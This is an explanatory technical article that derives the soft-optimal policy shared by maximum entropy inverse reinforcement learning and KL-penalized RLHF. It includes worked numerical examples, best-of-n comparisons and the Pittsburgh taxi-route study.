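# The soft-optimal policy in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and in KL-regularized language model alignment

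## What problems do inverse reinforcement learning and language model alignment each solve?

Reinforcement learning trains a system, largely by trial and error, to behave in ways that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Language model alignment, as the term is used here, takes a model that can already write fluent text and trains it further so that its responses suit its users. This training usually increases the reward the responses earn while penalizing the model for diverging from an earlier version of itself.

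Inverse reinforcement learning and language model alignment both use the soft-optimal policy. It is calculated by multiplying each option's probability under a reference distribution by the exponential of its reward (after dividing the reward by a constant), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The policy is "soft" because good options gain probability while bad ones keep some of theirs.

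### States, actions and rewards

Both fields describe behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines an MDP by its states, its actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition distribution that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each step. The MDP also has a horizon, the number of steps, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, whose return is its discounted sum of rewards. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

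*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as its simplest example. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The transition is given by the physics of the room, which the thermostat cannot change, although it can affect the temperature through the heater. A sensible policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise, and a learner that starts by switching the heater at random should gradually learn a similar policy.

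That policy always produces the same action at a given temperature. People are less consistent, so a theory that has to fit their behaviour must represent randomness.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a policy in a given state it is

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a|s)·log π(a|s).

In maximum entropy IRL, as Gleave and Toyer describe it, the demonstrator maximizes return plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how random its policy is. A policy that always takes the same action has entropy 0, and one that splits evenly between two actions has entropy log 2, about 0.693 with natural logarithms. The bonus lets the model explain a poor action as a random mistake, whereas a strictly optimal demonstrator would never take that action.

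The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

D_KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_a π(a|s)·log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

If the reference policy π_ref gives two responses probability 0.5 each, and a trained policy π gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511, so KL divergence depends on their order and is not a true distance. With the trained policy first, as here, the divergence is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under π_ref, but it stays finite if π gives zero probability to a response that is likely under π_ref.

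When the reference policy is uniform over n options, D_KL(π‖π_ref) = log n − H(π). In the example, H(π) is 0.325, so the KL divergence is 0.693 − 0.325, which is again 0.368. Penalizing KL from a uniform reference therefore differs from rewarding entropy only by a constant, which is why the two fields can share a formula.

### Behaviour without a reward

Writing down a reward is often the hard part of reinforcement learning. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives driving as an example. A good driver balances several aims at once, and it is much easier to watch one drive than to specify exactly how to trade those aims off. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The paper gives two uses for this, teaching a machine by demonstration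 and finding out what reward a natural system is optimizing.

Behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that zero reward everywhere is always a solution, because it makes every policy optimal. Ambiguity between non-trivial rewards is a more serious problem. Suppose an observer sees the heater go on below 70°F and off above it, and this policy is optimal under Lambert's reward. The policy is also optimal if the reward near the target is 10 instead of 1, or if the reward ignores comfort and gives 1 for following the rule "on below 70, off otherwise". These rewards can favour different behaviour in a house where the radiators stay hot for an hour after the heater goes off. There, the comfort reward favours switching off early, while the rule-following reward still favours switching off at 70, which overheats the room.

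Gleave and Toyer classify these differences by their consequences. Rescaling the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the optimal policy. Nor does potential-based shaping, which adds γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, where Φ is some function of the state and γ is the discount factor (1 if there is no discounting). These differences don't matter to anyone who only wants good behaviour. Other differences do change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited, and the recording gives no information about what to do in those states.

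Of Ng and Russell's two uses, the ambiguity matters less for imitating the demonstrator than for identifying the reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each step, such as the type of road. A learner whose expected feature totals match the demonstrator's then earns the same expected return, whatever the true weights are. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, can therefore guarantee nearly the demonstrator's reward even when the data don't determine the reward function. Because many distributions over trajectories match the same totals, they choose the one with the highest entropy.

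### From pretraining to a KL penalty

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. For Meta's Llama 3, that collection contained more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The pretrained model is good at continuing documents, which is a different skill from answering people. Lambert shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further, gives the name and the dates of his two terms and stops.

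Much of that further training derives from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert treats OpenAI's recipe as canonical. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example responses, and training on about 13,000 prompts raised the likelihood of those responses. The resulting model is the reference policy in the later stages.

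Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels contain a good deal of sincere disagreement.

From these pairs Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). A comparison records only which response won, so training needs an assumption that connects wins to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

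P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Zeng and colleagues derive the model by assuming a judge who perceives each response's reward plus an independent random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the logistic formula gives the choice probabilities exactly.

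The formula depends only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. A milder form of IRL's ambiguity therefore remains. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with it by convention, shifting the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average reward of zero. Their reward models predicted the choices of contractors in the training set 72.4% of the time and those of held-out contractors 69.6% of the time, not far from the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other.

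A more basic objection is that when people's preferences are averaged, there may be no reward that fits the result. Zeng and colleagues imagine three people ranking three answers. One person ranks them 3, 1, 2, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 1, 2, 3. Each ranking is coherent, yet two of the three people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. No assignment of rewards can reproduce these majority preferences, because r₁ would have to exceed r₂, r₂ exceed r₃, and r₃ exceed r₁. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such data still produces a reward, but it doesn't represent any particular person's preferences.

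The last stage is reinforcement learning. On about 31,000 further prompts the model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model to raise

E[r(x, y)] − β·D_KL(π‖π_ref).

The constant β, the temperature, sets how heavily the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. If the first of the two responses above has reward 1 and the second has reward 0, keeping the even split scores 0.5. Moving to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 raises the expected reward to 0.9 but incurs a penalty of 0.368·β. The net score is then 0.863 at β = 0.1, which is better than the even split, and 0.164 at β = 2, which is worse.

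The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and that it also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. (Their own method, DPO, fits the policy to comparisons with no separate reward model.)

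Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. That result reflects the whole training procedure, which also included some updates from the pretraining objective to protect performance on standard language benchmarks. The shared formula has no term for these updates. Lambert now describes RLHF as one component of a longer process, alongside SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which covers tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer.

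### Text as a decision process

Applying IRL to language models requires defining the states and actions of text generation. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define the token MDP in *From r to Q*. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the text, and a special end token stops the process. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) give a small example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. The starting state is "The color of the sky". The action "is" always leads to "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" then completes the sentence.

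Text generation is a much simpler environment than a car or a thermostat, because its transitions are deterministic and known. But it comes without a reward, so Sun and van der Schaar class it as an MDP whose reward function must be learned from data, which is the problem IRL was designed to solve.

We can also describe the same process more coarsely as a contextual bandit, where the prompt is the state, the entire response is one action, and the episode ends after that action. In practice, RLHF uses both descriptions, because the reward model scores a finished response while PPO works token by token. In the token MDP, the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses by the sums of their token rewards, usually with no discounting (γ = 1). If every token except the last has reward zero, the two descriptions assign the same probability to every comparison. Spreading the reward over the tokens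 lets us ask which part of a response contributed to it.

### Reading the formula in both directions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from recorded behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the probability of a path falls exponentially with its cost, and then look for the costs that fit the recorded paths. The soft-optimal form is therefore a hypothesis about the demonstrator. Language model alignment first fits a reward to comparisons and then looks for a policy. That policy has the soft-optimal form because it is the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, which doesn't require assuming that people choose their words this way.

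Zeng and colleagues connect the two problems through discrete choice theory, which researchers had earlier used to study things like how people choose between modes of urban transport. A demonstration is a choice of one response from all possible responses, a comparison is a choice of one from two, and both are evidence about a reward.

The formula that both fields share can also be inverted to recover a reward from a policy. If a model is soft-optimal for some reward, then β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the reference model's equals that reward, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. One could then infer what a language model has been trained to pursue, as IRL infers a driver's reward from the driver's behavior. This inference assumes that the model is soft-optimal for its training reward, which training achieves only approximately. Anyone can also compute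 the log-ratio between any two language models, even if neither was trained on a reward.

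## Why does a KL penalty give the reference policy times exponentiated reward?

For a single prompt, with each complete response y treated as one action, the RLHF objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ_y π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

If β were zero, the best policy would always give the highest-reward response. For any positive β, the best policy is the soft-optimal one, as a few lines of algebra show.

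### Rewriting the objective

Both sums average over π, so they can be combined. Writing r(y) as β·log exp(r(y)/β) moves the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β·Σ_y π(y)·log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β))].

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the product π_ref·exp(r/β). But the product isn't a probability distribution, because its values needn't add up to one. Their total is the partition function,

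Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β),

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

Substituting Z·π*(y) for the product and taking log Z out of the sum leaves

J(π) = β·log Z − β·D_KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. By Gibbs' inequality, the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are identical. The maximum is therefore β·log Z, and π* is the only policy that reaches it. Rafailov and colleagues give this proof for an arbitrary reward function, so it holds whether or not the reward came from human comparisons. The quantity β·log Z is the soft value of the prompt, and a recursion over states generalizes this value to decisions with several steps.

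The identity also shows that every other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly its scaled KL divergence from π*, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same problem as minimizing the divergence from π*.

A second derivation makes it clearer where the exponential comes from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) differentiates the objective with respect to each probability, using a multiplier λ to keep the total at one, and obtains

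r(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

The log-ratio log(π/π_ref) must therefore rise linearly with reward, so the ratio π/π_ref is exponential in reward. The exponential comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. If the penalty were instead the average squared ratio under the reference policy, the ratio would rise linearly with reward wherever it was above zero.

Some researchers set a KL budget and maximize expected reward within it. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the solution has the same form, with β chosen so that the policy uses the whole budget. It also shows that any policy that stays within the budget and nearly achieves the best expected reward must be close to π*, whatever method produced it. If the policy's expected reward is within ε of the best, its KL divergence from π* is at most ε/β.

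### An example with four responses

Suppose a model writes two tokens, each of them a or b, and the reference policy gives each of the four possible responses probability 0.25. Let β = 1, and let the rewards of aa, ab, ba and bb be 1.386, 0, 0.693 and 0, so that their exponentials are 4, 1, 2 and 1. Then

Z = 0.25·(4 + 1 + 2 + 1) = 2,

and π* gives the four responses probabilities 0.5, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125.

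This policy has an expected reward of 0.866 and a KL divergence of 0.173 from the reference. Its score is 0.693, or log 2, which is the value the formula gives. The reference policy has no penalty and scores 0.520. A policy that always answers aa earns the highest possible reward, 1.386, but its penalty is also 1.386, so it scores 0, which is worse than leaving the model untrained.

Changing β while keeping the rewards fixed gives the following policies.

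| β | aa | ab | ba | bb | β·log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | <0.001 | 0.001 | <0.001 | 1.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.727 | 0.045 | 0.182 | 0.045 | 0.852 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.272 | 0.237 | 0.254 | 0.237 | 0.537 |

As β tends to zero, π* puts all its probability on aa, and β·log Z approaches the highest reward, 1.386. If several responses tied for the highest reward, π* would split the probability among them in proportion to their reference probabilities. As β tends to infinity, π* approaches the reference policy, and β·log Z approaches the reference policy's average reward, 0.520.

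For any two responses, the formula gives

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂))·exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If one response's reward is β higher than another's, its odds against the other are e (about 2.72) times what they are under the reference policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a reported value of β means little unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

A response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under π*, however large its finite reward, because the formula multiplies by the reference probability. High-reward responses that are possible but rare under the reference can make π* hard to approach by sampling. How hard depends largely on what *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) calls "coverage", which is how well the reference's probability extends to high-reward responses.

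### Prior and likelihood

Bayes' rule also multiplies a starting distribution by a set of weights and then renormalizes. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior. They introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether a response is "optimal" and let exp(r/β) be the probability of a yes. Probabilities can't exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting a constant from every reward can ensure this without changing π*.

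In the example, subtracting 1.386 from each reward gives likelihoods of 1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for aa, ab, ba and bb. The probability of a yes under the prior is 0.5, and conditioning on a yes again gives 0.5, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125. One could sample from π* without training by using rejection sampling, which draws responses from the reference and keeps aa every time, ba half the time, and ab or bb a quarter of the time. On average, this takes two draws for each response kept.

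On this reading, RLHF is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching among the distributions an adjustable model can represent. The RLHF objective, divided by β, is a lower bound on the log-probability of a yes, and the gap between the two is D_KL(π‖π*). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it was familiar from earlier work on control as inference.

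Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why the KL penalty belongs in the objective. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the best response, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They also point out that alignment can fail either because the target distribution is wrong or because the trained model approximates a good target poorly. The target need not come from exponentiated reward. For a chatbot that must never curse, we can assign likelihood 0 to responses that contain a curse and 1 to all others, which then keep their relative probabilities.

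They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that maximizing reward without a KL term leads to degenerate text, while methods that minimize a different divergence from a target work about as well as RLHF without being reinforcement learning. This is a reasonable case for thinking in terms of target distributions. But nobody measures the likelihood, which here is the probability that a response is "optimal", and the developer sets the strength of the evidence by choosing β.

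Bai and colleagues (2022) found in experiments that expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference. The formula for π* partly explains this. If rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the soft-optimal policy gains exactly s·√(2·D_KL(π*‖π_ref)) in expected reward, and the same relation holds approximately for other distributions when β is large. The explanation is incomplete because a model partway through training need not be soft-optimal for any β.

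The penalty may matter less in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) restates the Bayesian result but adds that using an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. It cites a finding that, at the same divergence, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true reward.

### Why nobody computes Z

The example has only four responses, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token responses, and Z is a sum over all of them. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore call the enumeration impractical in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

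But Z is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy, so one could try to estimate it from a sample, as *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) does. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) observes that this estimate needs only the rewards of the sampled responses, and that the difficulty comes from how those rewards are distributed. When high rewards are rare, the exponential makes a few responses dominate the average.

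Estimates of Z from samples can be very inaccurate for mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) still describes Z as intractable in this setting. Let p be the reference's chance of answering correctly. Then Z = 1 − p + p·exp(1/β). With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, Z is about 23, and π* answers correctly 96% of the time. A sample of 100 responses from the reference has a 90% chance of containing no correct answer, which gives an estimate of 1 for Z. If it contains one correct answer, the estimate is 221. Taking the logarithm of the estimate adds a downward bias, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average.

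*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses the same kind of average to estimate β·log Z for problems with 0/1 rewards. A modest sample would be enough for a usable estimate if the reference policy answered correctly half the time, or if β were 1.

### Approaching the optimum by training

Policy-gradient methods, including PPO, don't need to compute Z. They need only the penalized reward, r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), of each response the current model generates. Since β·log Z is a constant in the objective, it doesn't affect the gradient.

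At the optimum, every response has the same penalized reward, β·log Z, so moving probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. In the example, aa has reward 1.386 and log-ratio 0.693, which leaves a penalized reward of 0.693. The response ab has reward 0 and log-ratio −0.693, which leaves the same amount.

The trained model equals π* only if it can represent π* and training finds it. A neural network with limited capacity may be unable to represent it, so *From Approximation to Emergence* describes PPO as one approximate optimizer of the objective. Training does have an advantage over sampling from the reference, because the model's samples contain more correct answers as it improves, and responses that were initially rare become common enough to learn from. But if none of these responses appears early on, training has nothing to reinforce.

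### Approaching the optimum by sampling

One can also leave the reference model unchanged, sample n responses from it, and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. This is called best-of-n sampling. With n = 2 in the four-response example, and ties broken at random, the probabilities of aa, ab, ba and bb are 0.4375, 0.125, 0.3125 and 0.125. The KL divergence of this distribution from π* is only 0.011, and its penalized score is 0.682, against a maximum of 0.693.

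That closeness depends on the rewards. Best-of-n uses only their order, so raising the reward of aa from 1.386 to 100 would not change best-of-n's probabilities, while π* would put almost all its probability on aa. Soft best-of-n also uses the sizes of the rewards, picking one of the n responses with probability proportional to exp(r/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that this method's distribution converges to π* as n grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, its expected reward falls short of π*'s by a fraction of at most M/(M + n), where M is one less than the average number of draws that ideal rejection sampling would need to keep a response. In the mathematics example M is about 956, so the bound is about 49% with 1,000 samples and 9% with 10,000.

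Researchers can use the same reweighting to study π* without training a model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and weights each in proportion to its exponentiated reward, to check results first obtained with best-of-n. The weighted sample approximates an ideal KL-penalized policy but includes only responses that were drawn from the reference.

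Yang and colleagues note that in experiments, ordinary best-of-n often achieves a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than more elaborate reinforcement learning methods. No method can beat π* at that trade-off, so the trained models in those comparisons must have fallen short of it. To explain why best-of-n does so well, Yang and colleagues studied a simplified model in which tokens are independent draws from one distribution and the reward is a sum over tokens. In this model, if n = exp(Δ), where Δ is the KL budget, best-of-n and π* become asymptotically equivalent as responses get longer.

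Tokens in real text depend on one another. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend the comparison to Markov outputs, where each token's probabilities depend on a fixed number of preceding tokens. Their reward is a sum of terms, each depending on two adjacent contexts. For responses of m tokens and a budget of δ per token, they set n = exp(m·δ) and prove that the KL divergence between best-of-n and π*, divided by m, tends to zero as m grows.

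The conditions are hard to meet. At δ = 0.1, a 100-token response requires about 22,000 samples, and a 500-token response requires about 5·10²¹. A reward that depends on whether a whole argument is coherent also isn't a sum of local terms. And because the divergence is divided by m, the total divergence could keep growing as long as it grew more slowly than the length.

Exact agreement between best-of-n and π* is rarer still. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, for a single draw from a continuous distribution, the two are equal only if the rewards under the reference follow an exponential distribution reflected so that its long tail runs toward low rewards. The highest reward is then also the most common, the opposite of the mathematics example. In this continuous case with distinct rewards, they give the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference as log n − (n − 1)/n. It grows slowly,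 from 0.19 at n = 2 to 5.9 at n = 1,000, so a great deal of sampling produces a fairly small departure from the reference.

### Fitting the log-ratio by regression

Because every response has the same penalized reward under π*, one can also train a model by making those rewards equal. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) develops this into a method for training on responses from a different policy. Language model agents often take minutes to finish a task, so training systems let older copies of the model keep generating while the newest copy learns. The usual correction for this mismatch multiplies each response's contribution by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. These ratios can become extreme over long responses, and PPO clips them, which biases the update.

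Zhang instead measures the KL penalty from the sampler, the copy of the model that generated the data. Writing μ for the sampler, the optimum satisfies

β·log(π*(y)/μ(y)) = r(y) − β·log Z,

where Z is now an average over μ. Least-squares regression can fit this equation directly to the sampled responses, with no probability ratio multiplying the gradient.

The unknown β·log Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so the regression can fit it as a free intercept. The best-fitting intercept is the average reward under the sampler plus β·D_KL(μ‖π), which equals β·log Z exactly when π reaches π*. In the four-response example, with the uniform reference as the sampler, the intercept at π* is 0.520 + 0.173 = 0.693. Computing the intercept this way uses an average reward and an average log-ratio instead of an average of exponentials, which rare high rewards dominate. The remaining loss is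 proportional to the variance of the penalized reward. If the sampler gives every response nonzero probability, this loss is zero only at π*.

The regression needs at least two responses per prompt, or outside information about the intercept, because a single response always has zero variance. To work with one response, Zhang fits each token separately, using the sampler's own expected future rewards. That version generally targets a different policy from the whole-response π*.

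Measuring the penalty from the sampler also changes the result of repeated training. If each new model becomes the next sampler and every step reaches its optimum, k steps multiply the original policy by exp(k·r/β). Ten steps at β = 1 therefore give the same policy as a fixed reference at β = 0.1, so limiting the size of each step doesn't limit the total change. When the data come from several old copies at once, their targets differ and the trained model can only be a compromise between them. Zhang proves these properties but leaves large-scale experiments to future work, so it isn't yet known whether the method trains better models than PPO does.

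## How does maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning reach the same form?

The RLHF objective takes a reward as given, but maximum entropy IRL infers one from recorded paths, such as the routes of taxi drivers. Each path τ has a vector f(τ) of totals for a given list of features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Averaging these vectors over the recorded paths gives the demonstrator's feature counts, f̃. The method, which Ziebart and colleagues first set out in a 2007 extended abstract, picks the highest-entropy distribution over paths whose expected feature counts equal f̃. Solving for that distribution also produces a reward, and each path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

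### Matching feature counts

Many distributions can have the same feature counts. Suppose a demonstrator writes the four two-token responses from the earlier example with the soft-optimal probabilities for β = 1. The learner records only two features, whether the first token is a and whether the second token is a. Their averages are 0.625 and 0.75, which all three distributions below share.

| Distribution | aa | ab | ba | bb | Entropy |
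|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.213 |
| An alternative | 0.625 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.900 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.469 | 0.156 | 0.281 | 0.094 | 1.224 |

The alternative never produces ab, although the two averages don't rule it out. The maximum entropy distribution adds no such preferences. Here it treats the two tokens as independent, because the averages contain no information about how they are related.

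If a driver takes the bridge on some days and the tunnel on others, matching the driver's average feature counts requires a distribution over routes rather than a deterministic policy.

### From multipliers to reward weights

The problem is to maximize −Σ_τ P(τ)·log P(τ) subject to two constraints, Σ_τ P(τ)·f(τ) = f̃ and Σ_τ P(τ) = 1. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds each constraint to the objective with an adjustable weight:

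L = −Σ_τ P(τ)·log P(τ) + θ·(Σ_τ P(τ)·f(τ) − f̃) + λ·(Σ_τ P(τ) − 1).

Here θ is a vector with one multiplier per feature, and λ is a single number. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0.

The log-probability of a path is therefore θ·f(τ) plus a constant, and normalizing gives

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ))/Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ_τ exp(θ·f(τ)).

The multipliers act as reward weights, and the reward of a path is R(τ) = θ·f(τ). (The 2007 abstract treats the weights as costs, so its exponent has a minus sign.) The algebra is almost the same as in the one-step derivation for RLHF, but there the reward was an input and λ was the only multiplier.

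In the example, the weights are 0.511 for starting with a and 1.099 for ending with a. They give aa, ab, ba and bb rewards of 1.610, 0.511, 1.099 and 0, whereas the true rewards are 1.386, 0, 0.693 and 0. No weighting of these two features can reproduce the true rewards, because starting with a adds 0.693 when the second token is a and nothing when it is b. The guarantee that feature matching preserves the demonstrator's expected reward doesn't apply, since it requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the features. The expected true reward is 0.845 under the maximum entropy distribution and 0.866 for the demonstrator. Adding a third feature that equals 1 only for aa changes the three weights to 0, 0.693 and 0.693, which recovers the true rewards exactly.

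### Fitting the weights

The derivation gives the form of the distribution but not the values of θ. To find them, we can maximize the average log-probability of the recorded paths, which is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). Its gradient is

f̃ − Σ_τ P(τ)·f(τ),

the demonstrator's feature counts minus the model's. With both weights at zero, the model gives each of the four responses probability 0.25, so both of its feature counts are 0.5 and the gradient is (0.125, 0.25). A small step along the gradient raises both weights, the second by twice as much as the first. Training stops when the counts match. Among exponential models with these features, the maximum entropy distribution is therefore also the one that makes the demonstrations most likely.

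When each action has only one possible outcome, this log-probability is a concave function of θ, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. The model's feature counts are hard to compute because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) avoid listing the paths by working backward from the destination to get the probability of each action, then forward from the start to get the expected number of visits to each state.

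### Pittsburgh taxi drivers

They applied the method to GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The traces covered more than 100,000 miles and over 3,000 hours of driving across 12 weeks, and the researchers divided them into about 13,000 trips. They represented the road network as a deterministic MDP with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between segments as actions. They described each route with 22 features, which counted its miles in each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and its turns of each kind. They used a single set of feature weights for all destinations.

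They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the remainder. They tested on 7,403 trips, giving each model the origin and destination. The maximum entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 77.7% for the best competing model and 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route.

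The gain in predicting the single most likely route was small, but the gain in assigning probabilities was larger. Actual routes had an average log-probability of −6.85 under the maximum entropy model and −7.91 under a rival that applied the exponential separately at each junction. With natural logarithms, a typical route was about 2.9 times as likely under the maximum entropy model. But the researchers fitted their model over a restricted class of reasonably good paths, which leaves less probability for absurd detours and may account for some of the difference.

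The weights also made sense as driving penalties. Converted to time, with interstate driving fixed at 65 miles per hour, they included a penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads.

### Conditioning only on what has been revealed

The path formula works well for a road map, where each turn has a known result. When an action can have several possible results, we have to decide which entropy to maximize.

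Suppose a driver chooses a bridge or a tunnel with equal probability. The bridge is jammed half the time, and the tunnel is never jammed. The driver's choice has entropy log 2, or 0.693, but the whole path, including the traffic, has entropy 1.040 because traffic on the bridge is unpredictable. Maximizing path entropy would therefore favour the bridge for a reason unrelated to the driver's preferences. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this extra entropy "bonus entropy".

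The driver didn't know what traffic would follow when choosing, so a model of the decision shouldn't use that information. If it did, the entropy of the choice given the traffic would be 0.477, because a jam reveals that the driver took the bridge.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, therefore maximize the causal entropy,

H(A‖S) = Σ_t H(A_t | S_1, …, S_t, A_1, …, A_{t−1}).

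Each term measures the uncertainty about an action given only the states and actions up to that moment. For the driver this is 0.693, the entropy of the choice itself. If the outcome of every action is certain, causal entropy equals path entropy and the 2008 formula still holds.

Ziebart and colleagues also justify the maximum causal entropy policy in terms of prediction. Suppose an adversary can choose any behaviour that has the recorded feature counts, and the predictor loses −log p when an action it gave probability p occurs. Among predictors that use only the information revealed so far, this policy has the smallest worst-case expected loss. The argument assumes that the feature counts and transition probabilities are correct, but not that people randomize deliberately.

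### The backward recursion

Applying the Lagrangian step to causal entropy gives a separate distribution over actions at each state. Theorem 1 of the 2010 paper defines it recursively:

log Z(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a)·log Z(s′),

log Z(s) = log Σ_a Z(s,a),

π(a|s) = Z(s,a)/Z(s).

The calculation starts at the last step, where there is no next state and log Z(s,a) equals θ·f(s,a), and works backward one step at a time. At each step, it averages log Z over the possible next states, because the environment determines which one occurs, and combines log Z(s,a) across actions through a log of summed exponentials, because the demonstrator chooses the action.

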